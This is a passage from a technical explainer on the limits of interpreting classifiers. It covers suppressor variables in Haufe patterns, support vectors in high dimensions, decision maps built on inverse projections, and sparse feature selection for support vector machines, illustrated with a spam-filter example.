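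In this simulation, the much simpler method of computing each channel's covariance with the class label, without a classifier, did as well as the patterns. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the two methods give identical results. The model's weights are the inverse of the features' covariance matrix times the covariances between the features and the label, so multiplying them by that matrix gives those covariances back. A pattern computed this way therefore describes the data much more than how the classifier uses them.

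Whether that is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. A surgeon who wants to know where in the brain an activity occurs needs the pattern, and Haufe and colleagues warn that using the weights to choose where to cut could be disastrous. Someone auditing a filter may instead want to know what would change its decisions. In the heartbeat example, raising x₂ by 3 without changing x₁ lowers a case's score from 1 to −2 and reverses its class. An attacker who can manipulate x₂ can therefore easily evade the classifier, but the pattern doesn't reveal this because its entry for x₂ is zero.

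The opposite error is also possible. If we add a third feature, x₃, that equals the signal plus its own noise, and keep the classifier's weights at (1, −1, 0), the pattern becomes (1, 0, 1). It assigns 1 to x₃, which has no effect on the score, and 0 to x₂, which the score depends on. The weights describe what the classifier does with each feature, while the pattern describes which features go with its scores in the data. Suppressors refute the practice of using one list of numbers for both purposes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) less accurately treats them as refuting the idea that linear models are easy to interpret.

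If a classifier has not isolated the signal well, channels that contain only noise also show up in its pattern, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. Patterns can be more misleading for curved classifiers. In the earlier example where the class is the sign of a product of three features, each feature has zero covariance with a perfect classifier's score, so the pattern is zero for all three features even though all of them are essential.

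### Later work on suppressors

Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of popular explanation methods would report in their two-feature case. They defined a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so a suppressor should get zero. Many methods gave it credit, including one that shuffles a feature's values among cases and measures the loss of accuracy, and another that finds the smallest change to a case that would reverse its predicted class. Haufe's pattern gave it exactly zero, as did a measure of how much the average score varies with a feature's value. The methods that gave zero all use the correlations in the training data, whereas most of the others examine only the model. The comparison depends largely on the definition of importance, because a method that reports what the model reacts to should give the suppressor some credit.

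A two-feature problem is also far from realistic, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the trouble extends to common explanation methods for other machine learning models. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to prevent it by making the features uncorrelated before training. They used small artificial images in which a classifier had to identify shapes made of four blocks, so they knew which pixels mattered. Blurring the background made neighbouring pixels correlated, which created suppressors. They then tested 16 explanation methods with five ways of reducing the correlations, using logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

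Explanations were less accurate with the blurred background, but three of the five transformations brought average performance nearly back to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds. The gains varied a good deal between explanation methods. In the theoretical two-feature case, only partial regression removes the suppressor. It replaces each feature with what is left after predicting it from the others. In the heartbeat example, it turns x₁ into x₁ − x₂, which is the signal itself, and the other feature no longer needs a weight. On the images, however, partial regression did less well than the three best transformations, so a correction that is exact for two features may not be the best one for 64.

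Haufe's correction is still in use. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from brain connections, and *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies it to models of bone strength. According to the bone study, a pattern is neither a causal effect nor a rate of change of strength.

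### When every example is a support vector

A classifier with a Gaussian kernel has no list of weights on words, so the support vectors are the only parts of it that a person might recognise. The lowest ratio of support vectors to training examples that Cortes and Vapnik reported was 0.03. At that ratio, a filter trained on 1,000 emails would have 30 support vectors, few enough for anyone to read. A reader might hope that those 30 emails summarise what the filter learned from all 1,000.

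Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2022), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, prove that when the number of dimensions is large enough relative to the number of examples, the probability that every training example is a support vector approaches 1. They also report a later result by Ardeshir and colleagues that, for standard Gaussian features, this change happens at around 2n ln n dimensions for n examples, or about 13,800 dimensions for 1,000 examples.

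The reason is that in so many dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so weights fitted to all but one of them don't place the remaining example far enough on its own class's side to make it redundant. Hsu and colleagues state the condition using the shortest weight vector that gives every example but one a score of exactly 1 or −1, according to its class. They show that all the examples are support vectors exactly when, whichever one is left out, its score under that vector, multiplied by its class label (1 or −1), is less than 1.

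A rough calculation then gives the threshold. With d independent features, the missing example is nearly perpendicular to the rest, so its score is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The largest of n such scores is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 if

√(2 log n) × √(n/d) < 1, or d > 2n log n

The theorem of Hsu and colleagues requires that the boundary pass through the origin, so there is no constant b, and that training allow no example inside the margin or on the wrong side. There must be at least as many dimensions as examples. The features must either be independent and rarely take extreme values, or come from a random rotation. The labels hardly matter, and can even be unrelated to the features.

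Past the threshold, a reader also learns little from the coefficients, because no small group of examples stands out as determining the boundary. Every example has a score of exactly 1 or −1, and the same calculation implies that the coefficients typically differ from their average by a fraction of about √(n/d). For 1,000 examples, that is 27% at the threshold and 10% with 100,000 dimensions.

The classifier may still be accurate even if its list of support vectors is too long to read easily. The bound described earlier limits the expected error to the share of training examples that are support vectors, so when every example is one, it only limits the error to 100%. But Hsu and colleagues describe a family of data sets for which the error on new cases shrinks to zero even though every training example is a support vector.

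When the number of examples, n, is much larger than the number of dimensions, d, only a small share of the examples are support vectors. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon for independent Gaussian features and classes that a flat boundary can separate, in which this share approaches 0.952 × d/n. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, fewer than 1% of the examples are support vectors. Multiplying the share by n gives about 0.952 × d support vectors, however many examples there are. A filter with 1,899 independent Gaussian features would therefore have about 1,800 support vectors. Reading them would take longer than reading the 1,899 weights, because each support vector is a list of 1,899 numbers.

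Emails do not have independent Gaussian features, and the number of columns in a data set can be a poor guide to whether the theorem applies. When features vary by different amounts, Hsu and colleagues replace d with two *effective dimensions*, one of which is the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance. If 9,999 features have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 1,000, this effective dimension is only 11. They compare two cases, each with 32 training points and 32,769 features made from waves of different frequencies. All 32 points were support vectors when the effective dimensions were about 108 and 22, but only 18 were when the effective dimensions were about 3 and 2.

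Real classes also overlap, which adds support vectors because every training example that violates the margin is one. If the filter misclassifies 5% of a million training emails, at least 50,000 of them are support vectors. A variant called the ν-SVM lets the user set a minimum share of support vectors. Hsu and colleagues cite a result that, under general conditions, all of its support vectors violate the margin in the limit of many examples and a fixed number of dimensions. A person who read the support vectors would see the ambiguous and mislabelled emails and could easily get a strange idea of typical spam.

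### Similar to everything

The concentration of distances makes the list harder to use when the kernel is Gaussian. With 500 spam and 500 ordinary training messages, 10,000 standard Gaussian features, and σ set to 100, as in the earlier example, each message has a similarity of 1 to itself and about 0.37 to each of the other 999. Training gives all 1,000 messages coefficients of roughly 1.6. A new message's similarities to the spam examples add up to about 184, as do its similarities to the ordinary ones. The class depends on the small difference between these totals. An explanation that listed the ten most similar support vectors would cover about 1% of the total similarity.

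A smaller σ increases the relative contrast but makes all the similarities tiny. With σ at 20, a message one standard deviation closer than average is about 1.4 times as similar as an average one. But the average similarity is only about 10⁻¹¹, so each training message has almost no similarity to any message but itself. As with distances, tight clusters or a low intrinsic dimension can prevent the problem.

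### Shorter lists of examples

Engineers have reasons other than readability to want fewer support vectors, since the classifier has to compare each new case with all of them. *Reduced-set methods*, which Chris Burges introduced in the 1990s, start from a trained classifier and look for a shorter weighted list of points that gives nearly the same scores. Some versions choose points from the existing support vectors, and others construct new ones. In either case the aim is to bring the new weight vector in the feature space, w′, as close as possible to the original w. A computer can measure the gap without any feature-space coordinates, because

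‖w − w′‖² = w·w − 2w·w′ + w′·w′

and each term on the right is a weighted sum of kernel values between points on the two lists.

With a Gaussian kernel and an unchanged constant b, no score anywhere in the input space can change by more than this gap, ‖w − w′‖. If the gap is 0.1, every case whose original score was above 0.1 or below −0.1 keeps its class. No shorter list can reproduce the original scores exactly, however, because the feature-space points of distinct cases are linearly independent under this kernel.

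With a linear classifier, by contrast, a single point can always replace the support vectors. In the two-message example, one "message" at (0.5, 0.5) with a coefficient of 1 can replace both, because its dot product with a case equals the original weighted sum. This point is the weight vector. For the spam filter, the shortest list of examples would therefore contain one artificial email with 1,899 entries, many of them negative, and reading it would pose the same problems as reading the weights.

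The list of support vectors may also not be unique. With the squared dot product as the kernel, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to define a circle around the origin, since their kernel values add up to x₁² + x₂². The points (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give the same sum for every case, so they define the same classifier. Depending on which pair they saw, someone inspecting it might think that the two axes had a special role, or that two slanted directions did.

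The *relevance vector machine*, which Michael Tipping developed around 2000, is a different classifier, trained from scratch. Like a support vector machine, it computes its score as a weighted sum of kernels centred on training examples. Each coefficient has its own prior distribution, a bell curve around zero whose width sets how large the coefficient is likely to be. Training adjusts the widths to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For most examples the best width is zero, which fixes the coefficient at zero and removes the example from the sum. Tipping found that the remaining examples, called relevance vectors, were usually far fewer than the support vectors for the same data and tended to be more typical of their classes.

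A relevance vector machine's short list has drawbacks for a reader. Training the widths can end at different solutions from different starting points, unlike training a support vector machine. The coefficients can also have either sign, so a spam example may count *against* classifying similar messages as spam, which cannot happen with support vectors. And a relevance vector machine is a separate model, so its list reveals nothing certain about a support vector machine already in use.

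Even a very short list of support vectors doesn't show which features make a new case similar to an example. Suppose each feature records only whether a word is present. The squared distance between two messages is the number of words that appear in only one of them. Two messages that each differ from a spam example by ten words have the same Gaussian similarity to it, even if one lacks "free", "winner" and "click" and the other lacks only words such as "the" and "of". The classifier can still treat "free" as a sign of spam, but only because more of the spam examples contain it, or because those that do have larger coefficients. To discover this, a reader would have to check which examples contain each of the 1,899 words, while keeping track of all the examples' coefficients.

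## Can a two-dimensional picture show the boundary?

Plots of raw features or random combinations of features hide most of what a classifier does. But an analyst who has the trained classifier can use it to choose a better view. When the boundary is flat, one well-chosen plot shows exactly where every case lies relative to it.

### The direction a flat view must contain

Suppose a linear classifier has the score f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3, and we plot only the first two features. The point (1, 1) represents every case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The score is −1 if x₃ is 0 and 1 if x₃ is 2. Every other point also represents cases with both positive and negative scores, because a high enough x₃ makes the score positive and a low enough x₃ makes it negative. Each side of the boundary therefore covers the whole plot, even though the boundary is flat.

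The same argument works in any number of dimensions. A flat view has two perpendicular axes, u and v, and plots a case x at the position (u·x, v·x). The weight vector w is the sum of a part in the viewing plane and a remainder r perpendicular to it. Moving a case from x to x + t·r leaves its position on the plot unchanged but changes its score by t‖r‖². So unless r is zero, every pixel contains points with every possible score. If r is zero, the viewing plane contains w, all the points on a pixel have the same score, and the boundary appears as a straight line.

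Real cases don't fill the whole space, so the mixing is usually partial. If the third feature in the example always lay between 0.9 and 1.1, only pixels where x₁ + x₂ is between 1.9 and 2.1 would be mixed. A plot that leaves out the weight vector can still be useful if the scores vary little in the directions it hides.

The safest two-dimensional picture of a linear support vector machine uses the weight vector as its horizontal axis. The boundary is then a vertical line, with a parallel line on each side for the margin. The vertical axis can be any perpendicular direction, such as the one along which the cases vary most. A case's position on the vertical axis does not affect its predicted class, but the axis spreads out cases that would otherwise overlap.

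Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, choose both axes with a single formula. They look for the flat view that minimises

α × (error in reconstructing the features) + (1 − α) × (error in reproducing the classifier's scores)

When α is 1, the classifier drops out of the formula, leaving ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest spread. With two classes and a small α, such as 0.05, the view reproduces the scores almost exactly and still has an axis left for other variation. A classifier with more than two classes gives each case several scores, and reproducing them all takes at least as many axes as there are classes, so two dimensions are not enough.

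They tried the method with several linear classifiers, including a support vector machine, on measurements of iris flowers. They also tried it on data about whether molecules interfere with an enzyme that nerve cells need. In the view with the greatest spread, toxic and harmless molecules were so mixed that a classifier trained on the view labeled every molecule harmless. As α decreased, the toxic molecules became easier to distinguish and predictions from the view improved.

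### The histogram of scores

When the horizontal axis runs along the weight vector, a case's horizontal position is its score, apart from a constant scale and shift. An analyst can drop the vertical axis and draw a histogram of the scores, with marks at 0 for the boundary and at 1 and −1 for the edges of the margin. Cherkassky and Dhar (2010) proposed this for support vector machines in *Simple Method for Interpretation of High-Dimensional Nonlinear SVM Classification Models*. The histogram also works with a kernel, because the score is still a single number. The score then gives the case's position along the weight vector in the feature space, even if that space has infinitely many dimensions.

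The histogram shows how many cases are on the wrong side of the boundary, how many are inside the margin, and whether one class is more spread out than the other. It doesn't show which features produced a score, and two spam messages with no words in common can be in the same bar.

With a Gaussian kernel, a message can score near zero because it is close to the boundary or, like the one at (10, 10) in the earlier example, because it resembles none of the support vectors. The histogram puts both kinds in the same bar. An analyst can tell them apart by also plotting each message's distance to its nearest support vector.

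### Separation that means nothing

*Visualization and Interpretation of SVM Classifiers*, by Dhar and Cherkassky, reviews several ways of drawing support vector machines and the problems with them, and mentions genomics and brain imaging as applications. Studies in these fields often measure thousands of features on a hundred people or fewer, so a histogram of the training cases can look perfect even when the classifier has learned nothing.

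A straight line can separate any three points on a sheet of paper by label, whichever of two labels each point has, as long as the points are not all on one line. But if four points form a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965 for points in general position, which means that no three are on a line, no four are on a plane if there are three or more dimensions, and so on. For N such points in d dimensions, the share of all labellings that a flat boundary can separate equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. For four points on a sheet of paper, this is the chance of at most two heads in three tosses, or 7/8, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings.

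With 100 points, a flat boundary can separate about 3.5% of the possible two-class labelings in 40 dimensions, exactly half in 49, about 96.5% in 58 and all of them in 99. In a study with 100 patients and 99 or more features, a perfect boundary between "ill" and "healthy" will therefore exist even if someone shuffled the diagnoses.

Besides separating, the training cases may land on the same few values, which Marron, Todd and Ahn (2007) called *data piling* in *Distance-Weighted Discrimination*. When many cases become support vectors in high dimensions and none may violate the margin, the histogram shrinks to two spikes at 1 and −1.

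We can estimate this effect in the earlier example with 1,000 features, where the class averages differ by 0.1 on every feature. Suppose we train on 50 cases from each class and make the boundary pass through the midpoint between the class averages. Nearly all 100 training cases then score exactly 1 or −1. New cases average only about 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 within each class, so the classifier gets about a quarter of them wrong.

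Now suppose a coin toss decides each training label. The training histogram still has the same two spikes, but the scores of new cases average about zero for both classes, and the classifier is wrong half the time. No one could tell the useful classifier from the useless one by looking at the training cases. The spikes appear because training adjusts 1,000 weights to fit only 100 scores.

Drawing new cases in the same histogram, in a different colour, remedies this. Marron and colleagues also proposed a different classifier that uses every training case's distance from the boundary and so produces less piling. The same warning applies to a two-dimensional plot with the weight vector as an axis, where piled-up cases form two vertical lines.

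### Tours

An analyst can watch many flat views in sequence instead of choosing one. A *tour* is an animated scatter plot of the cases in which the viewing plane rotates smoothly from one position to the next. *Gaining insights into support vector machine pattern classifiers using projection-based tour methods* (2001) brought tours to support vector machines. Cook, Caragea and Honavar (2004) then used tours on a collection of Italian olive oils, where the task is to use an oil's fatty acids to identify where it was produced. They thought support vector machines suited this approach because a boundary with a wide margin resembles the division the eye sees between two groups.

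To include the boundary in the animation, a programmer can generate artificial cases throughout the range of the data and keep those whose scores are close to zero. In most frames of the tour, these cases form a broad smear. If the boundary is flat, the smear narrows to a thin line when the viewing plane contains the weight vector. The analyst can stop there and read how much each feature contributes to the direction across the line. Caragea, Cook and colleagues (2008) used tours to examine clusters, outliers and the shape of the boundaries between clusters, and to judge which features matter. They also found tours helpful, alongside cross-validation, for choosing the classifier's settings.

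A tour works well for the olive oil data, which have only eight features, one for each fatty acid. In d dimensions, a random viewing plane has a probability of 0.25^((d − 2)/2) of coming within 30° of a given direction. With eight features, this is one plane in 64, so someone watching for a few minutes would probably see a good view. With the spam filter's 1,899 words, it is about one in 10^571. A programmer can steer the tour towards the weight vector, but with a linear classifier the computer could have drawn the resulting view directly, without a tour.

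### Slices

A slice avoids the mixing in a different way. It fixes the value of every other direction, so each pixel stands for one case instead of the range of cases that a pixel in a projection covers. The computer can classify that case and colour the pixel to match, so the picture is exact for any classifier, with or without a kernel. An analyst could choose three emails, take the plane that passes through them, and see where the filter's boundary cuts it.

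However, a slice shows the boundary only on that plane, and in many dimensions almost no data are near it. With eight independent standard normal features, about 1.4% of cases are within a distance of 1 from a plane through the centre. With 20 features, about three in a billion are. Most of a slice through the space of possible emails would show how the filter classifies combinations of word counts that no email has ever had.

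A projection shows the data but puts points with different predictions in the same place. Predictions on a flat slice are exact, but the slice misses most of the data. Decision maps are based on the idea that a curved slice might do better by staying near the data.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Most curved maps start with *t-SNE* or *UMAP*, two methods that arrange cases on a plane so that neighbours in the data stay neighbours on the plane. Both convert the distances between cases into similarities that fall quickly as distance grows, so only close neighbours have much effect. They then compute similarities between the points on the plane and move the points until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible.

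This focus on neighbours distorts distances, as the formula for UMAP shows. In the version that Schulz and colleagues set out, the similarity of another case to case i is

exp(−(d² − ρ)/s)

where d is the distance between the two cases, ρ is the squared distance from case i to its nearest neighbour, and s adjusts to how crowded the area around case i is. For the nearest neighbour, d² equals ρ, so the similarity is exp(0) = 1 however far away that neighbour is. An email at a distance of 50 from its nearest neighbour is tied to it just as strongly as an email at a distance of 0.1. The first email is very unusual and the second is ordinary, but the map tends to attach both of them to a group. The sizes of groups and the gaps between them are unreliable for the same reason, and so is a point's apparent distance from the other class.

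Cases that are far apart in the data can also overlap in the picture. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that cats and wild animals appeared in the same spot on a map of animal photographs, although the photographs could be separated in the original space. In the study of toxic molecules, Jorgensen and colleagues found that neither t-SNE nor UMAP distinguished the toxic ones, probably because both methods arrange molecules by overall similarity, and toxicity may depend on a small part of the structure.

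A scatter plot of this kind also has no boundary on it. t-SNE gives a position to each case it receives, but it has no formula for converting an empty part of the plot back into a high-dimensional point. Anyone who draws a line between the coloured groups by hand is dividing the plot without using the classifier.

### How a decision map is made

A *decision map* fills in the empty parts by running the classifier for every pixel. The steps are:

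1. Project the data onto a flat sheet, for example with UMAP.
2. Train an *inverse projection*, a function that takes a position on the sheet and returns a full list of features. Training brings the list for each projected case as close as possible to the original case.
3. Use this function to rebuild a high-dimensional point for each pixel.
4. Run the classifier on each rebuilt point.
5. Colour the pixel by the class that the classifier gives, often with the shade showing its confidence.

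An image of 500 by 500 pixels needs 250,000 runs of the classifier, which is practical even with thousands of features. The inverse projection is the difficult step, because projecting the data to two dimensions destroys information. Flattening a hollow sphere onto a sheet, for example, puts one point from the front and one from the back on each spot. An inverse function trained to minimise squared error returns the average of the two points, which is inside the sphere, where there are no data. The map then shows the classifier's outputs on a disc through the middle of the sphere.

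Some methods use the classifier in the first step too. DeepView, developed by Schulz and colleagues, measures the distance between two cases by dividing the path between them into small steps. For each step, it adds a mix of the ordinary distance and the change in the classifier's predicted probabilities. Cases on opposite sides of a boundary therefore end up further apart on the sheet. This makes the map clearer, but a wide gap between two classes may come from how DeepView measures distance rather than from a gap in the data.

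Different classifiers can also produce the same map of this kind. The two earlier classifiers agree whenever "free" and "winner" appear equally often, so their maps would be identical if every message in the data used the two words equally often. The map would follow the diagonal and show only the point where each boundary crosses it.

### A map covers only a surface

Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, tested whether real decision maps have the same limitation. They used three features of 100 iris flowers from two species, so they could draw the whole space and compare it with the maps. They trained six classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran each classifier on a grid of about 3.4 million points to find its true boundary,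 then made maps with three methods, including DeepView.

Each map covered only a surface that passed among the flowers in the three-dimensional space and cut the true boundary roughly at right angles. The line on the map was where the surface met the boundary. The maps did show some general properties of the boundaries. For example, the support vector machine, logistic regression and the neural network had visibly smoother boundaries than the other three classifiers.

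Other properties were easy to miss. The decision tree assigned one species to two separate regions, but only one of the three mapping methods showed both. When Wang and Telea later repeated the test using that method with a different projection in the first step, the map no longer showed the two regions, although the classifier still had them.

A map from two coordinates could in principle cover more than a two-dimensional surface. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that an infinitely crinkled curve can pass through every point of a square, and similar constructions exist for surfaces. Wang and Telea checked whether this happens in practice by estimating the local dimension of the rebuilt points on five data sets with 10 to 784 features. For two of the methods, the estimate was exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView had higher values near the data, up to 9, but its surface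 was also nearly flat locally in the areas they examined at higher resolution.

One of these data sets consists of images of handwritten digits, whose estimated dimension was about 53. After the computer projected and rebuilt the images, their estimated dimension was between 2 and 6, depending on which of three methods it used. Such estimates are rough, as the discussion of intrinsic dimension showed. In the extended study described below, another formula gave about 20 for the original images, but still only 2.5 to 7.6 for the rebuilt images with the same three methods.

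*Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2025) extended the earlier study with three more inverse projections. These too gave surfaces, though one was a plane with so much random noise added that its rebuilt digits were unrecognisable. The study also found that the smoothest surfaces miss many of the data points, while surfaces that stay very close to the data are often crumpled.

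A crumpled surface can cross a smooth boundary many times. Two of the methods, including DeepView, drew the support vector machine's smooth boundary as a complicated, broken line. An inspector could conclude from this that the classifier had overfitted its training data, when the complexity came from the map. Wang and Telea therefore recommend the methods with smoother surfaces, even though these are less faithful to the data.

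Smoother methods also have a weakness. For two of the three that the study recommends, neighbouring pixels along the boundaries on the map tended to correspond to points far apart in the data space. Wang and Telea treat such jumps as a sign that a map is unreliable there. The position of the boundary, which is what most readers want to know, may therefore be among the least trustworthy parts of these maps.

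Adding coordinates helps only up to a point, and people can't view a map with ten of them. When two of the methods were allowed to keep between 2 and 25 coordinates instead of just 2, the dimension of the rebuilt data rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at about 5 for one method, and for the other it stopped rising once 10 to 20 coordinates were available.

### Moving the surface

LCIP, a method by Wang, Dennig and colleagues, still maps a surface, but it lets the user move that surface. It trains one neural network to summarise in 16 numbers what the projection has lost about each case. A second network rebuilds a case from its position on the map and those 16 numbers. The user picks a place on the map and a target case, then moves a slider that shifts the numbers at that place towards the target's. The surface there moves towards the target, and the effect fades with distance on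 the map.

Without the slider, the rebuilt points had a local dimension of about 2, as with other methods. Pooling the points from 50 slider settings raised it to about 3. The researchers expect more targets to add more dimensions, but the user must view a separate map for each setting. Covering every combination of ten targets at 50 settings each would take about 10^17 maps, so the slider is better suited to exploring the area around a case of interest than to surveying the whole boundary.

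They demonstrated this use on a neural network with three input features and six classes, where moving the surface showed how the network classified points that the fixed map had missed. Their test with 15 users involved editing animal pictures, so it doesn't show whether the slider helps people understand a classifier. They also acknowledge that the controls are less intuitive for abstract features that people cannot view as images. A rebuilt email, for example, would be a list of 1,899 word counts, many of them fractions.

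### Changing what the map is made from

Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, keep the surface fixed but rearrange the cases. They compute Shapley values, which divide a model's score for a case among its features, and project those values instead of the features. Cases that the model classifies for similar reasons end up close together, even if their features differ. The inverse projection still returns ordinary features, so the model can classify the rebuilt points.

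The result was tested by measuring map accuracy, the share of cases that land on a pixel of the class the model gave them. The tests used convolutional neural networks on three sets of images: handwritten digits, house numbers photographed from the street, and a set with only airplanes, cats, deer and ships.

| Images | Model accuracy | Accuracy of ordinary map | Accuracy of Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
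| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Airplanes, cats, deer, ships | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The model classified 95.3% of the house numbers correctly, but the ordinary map showed a patchwork of tiny islands, which would suggest that the model made many errors. The Shapley map was much closer to the model's behaviour. On the four-class set, both maps were wrong about more than half of the cases. Each showed fewer than a fifth of the airplanes in an airplane region, so a reader would have thought that the model could hardly recognise airplanes. Early maps of the full ten-class collection, from which this set came, were less than 20% accurate.

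Map accuracy is also measured only at the pixels where a case lands. The gaps between cases, where a map adds something to a scatter plot, have no originals to compare with. For the four-class set, neither method rebuilt images that resembled the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the aim is to explore the model, not to reproduce the data. But many of the map's lines separate one unrecognisable blur from another, which limits what the map can reveal about photographs.

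These models were all neural networks, so the accuracy figures may not apply to support vector machines. The limitation to a surface still applies, because it comes from the inverse projection rather than the classifier.

### What a map can still be used for

Each pixel of a decision map shows the classifier's actual output for one rebuilt case. If a patch of spam colour appears in the middle of ordinary mail, the filter does classify those rebuilt messages as spam, and an analyst can print one out and test variations of it. In a toy example from Schulz and colleagues, the classifier produced such an island by overfitting a single training point. A map without islands is much weaker evidence that the classifier has none, because many may lie just off the surface the map shows.

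People can also use maps to find ways to change a model. On the Shapley map of house numbers, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions. Watkin and colleagues looked at the images in them and found that some regions contained light digits on a dark background and others dark digits on a light one. They retrained the network after filtering the 3s and 7s to keep only the edges, and report that accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. An earlier team had gained 0.65 points by filtering every digit. But a filter that depends on the digit can be used only on training images, because nobody knows in advance which digit a new image contains, so the gain is meaningful only if the test images were left unfiltered.

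Analysts can compare two classifiers on the same surface if the method builds that surface from the data alone. If a pixel has different colours on the maps of two spam filters, the filters classify that rebuilt message differently, and the analyst can examine the message. Even if the maps match everywhere, the filters may still classify messages that are not on the surface differently.

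## Does keeping only a few features make the classifier readable?

If the spam filter used ten words instead of 1,899, anyone could read its weights in a minute and score an email by hand. If it used two, a computer could plot its whole boundary, even with a kernel. Removing features is an alternative to finding a better way to visualize them all. Ordinary training doesn't remove features, because it gives nearly every word some weight.

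### A penalty that produces zeros

A linear support vector machine that tolerates some errors minimises

½(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × (total shortfall)

An example's shortfall is the amount by which its score, multiplied by its class label, falls below 1. Examples on the right side and outside the margin have none. The constant C sets the price of a shortfall. To get zeros, an analyst can replace the squares with absolute values:

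|w₁| + … + |wₙ| + C × (total shortfall)

Suppose a word is only slightly useful, so that giving it a weight of 0.1 reduces the second term by 0.03. The squared penalty for this weight is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, which is less than the reduction, so training uses the word. The absolute penalty is 0.1, so training leaves the weight at zero. Even at a weight of 0.01, the second term falls by only about 0.003, which is more than the squared penalty of 0.00005 but less than the absolute penalty of 0.01. The absolute penalty keeps a weight at zero whenever the reduction per unit of weight is less than 1, whereas the squared penalty does so only if a small change in either direction would not reduce the second term at all.

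The absolute-value version is a linear programme, and it always has a best solution with no more non-zero weights than training examples. A classifier trained on 38 patients therefore needs at most 38 genes, however many the study measured.

The two-message example shows a drawback, which is that one extra word in one email can decide which word a reader sees. To separate (1, 1) from (3, 3), the two weights must add up to at least 1. The squared penalty has a single best answer, (0.5, 0.5). The absolute penalty is the same for (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the software may return any of them. If the spam message contains "winner" four times instead of three, the only best answer is (0, 0.67), which drops "free". If it contains "free" four times and "winner" three times, the answer is (0.67, 0), which drops "winner".

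### A limit on the number of features

The absolute penalty gives only indirect control over the length of the list, through C. An analyst who wants at most k words can keep the squared penalty and add a limit:

½(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × (total shortfall), with at most k non-zero weights

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, traces attempts to find exact solutions to this problem back to 2007. There are about 1.6 × 10^26 ways to choose ten words from 1,899, so a computer cannot try them all. Bomze, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2024) note in *Feature selection in linear SVMs via hard cardinality constraint* that limiting the number of features makes training NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

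Exact methods give each word a switch that is either 0 or 1. The absolute value of the word's weight can be at most a constant M times its switch, so a switch at 0 forces the weight to 0. The switches can add up to at most k. The solver first allows fractional switches, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the objective for every allowed subset. It then fixes some switches, recomputes the bound, and discards each group of subsets whose bound is higher than the objective of the best subset found so far.

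How much the solver can discard depends on M. If M is 100, a weight of 0.5 needs a switch of only 0.005. All 1,899 words could then have weights of 0.5 with switches that add up to less than ten, so the bound is almost useless. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming for Feature Selection in Support Vector Machine* (Labbé, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2018) offered an exact procedure and a faster approximate one for a preset limit on the number of features. According to the survey, its formulation relies on narrowing the range that M allows, and Bomze and colleagues later found tighter bounds by a different method.

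Another approach trains a support vector machine on one subset of features and uses the result to derive a lower bound on the objective value that holds for every subset. It uses the accumulated bounds to choose the next subset, and finishes when the best value found equals the lowest value the bounds allow. *ESSI* (2026) applies this to features from inside a neural network, choosing up to 8 from 50 candidates. There are 537 million possible subsets of eight. Each run stops after 60 seconds and keeps the best subset found, which may not be the true optimum. The 50 candidates are the features whose averages differ most between the classes, so a suppressor like the heartbeat channel in the earlier example, which has the same average in both classes, would probably be excluded before the search began.

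*Cross-validated feature selection using least-squares support vector machines for binary classification* (Mori, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) lets the solver choose the number of features too, by looking for the subset that performs best in cross-validation. An analyst cross-validates by repeatedly holding back some cases, training on the rest and testing on those held back. Purcaru and colleagues had already solved this problem with ordinary support vector machines, but slowly. Mori and colleagues replaced the shortfall in training with the squared gap between each score and its target of 1 or −1. The best weights then satisfy a set of linear equations, which the solver can include directly.

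They used artificial data with 100 training cases. The average times per run were:

| Method | 10 candidate features | 20 candidate features |
|---|---|---|
| Purcaru and colleagues | 1.0–1.9 seconds | 61–169 seconds |
| Mori and colleagues (two versions) | 0.04–0.06 seconds | 3.6–21 seconds |
| Absolute-value penalty | under 0.01 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |

These times exclude the search for the best value of C or its equivalent, and the results for 20 features come from only five data sets per setting. Doubling the number of candidate features made the new methods roughly a hundred or more times slower. Cross-validation inside the solver accounts for much of the running time, so a search with k fixed in advance can handle more features. Even so, 20 candidates is far fewer than 1,899 words or several thousand genes.

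### Training, deleting and training again

Recursive feature elimination can start from thousands of features, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best subset. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) introduced it for gene activity data in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*. A computer trains a linear support vector machine, deletes the feature with the smallest squared weight, and repeats both steps with the remaining features.

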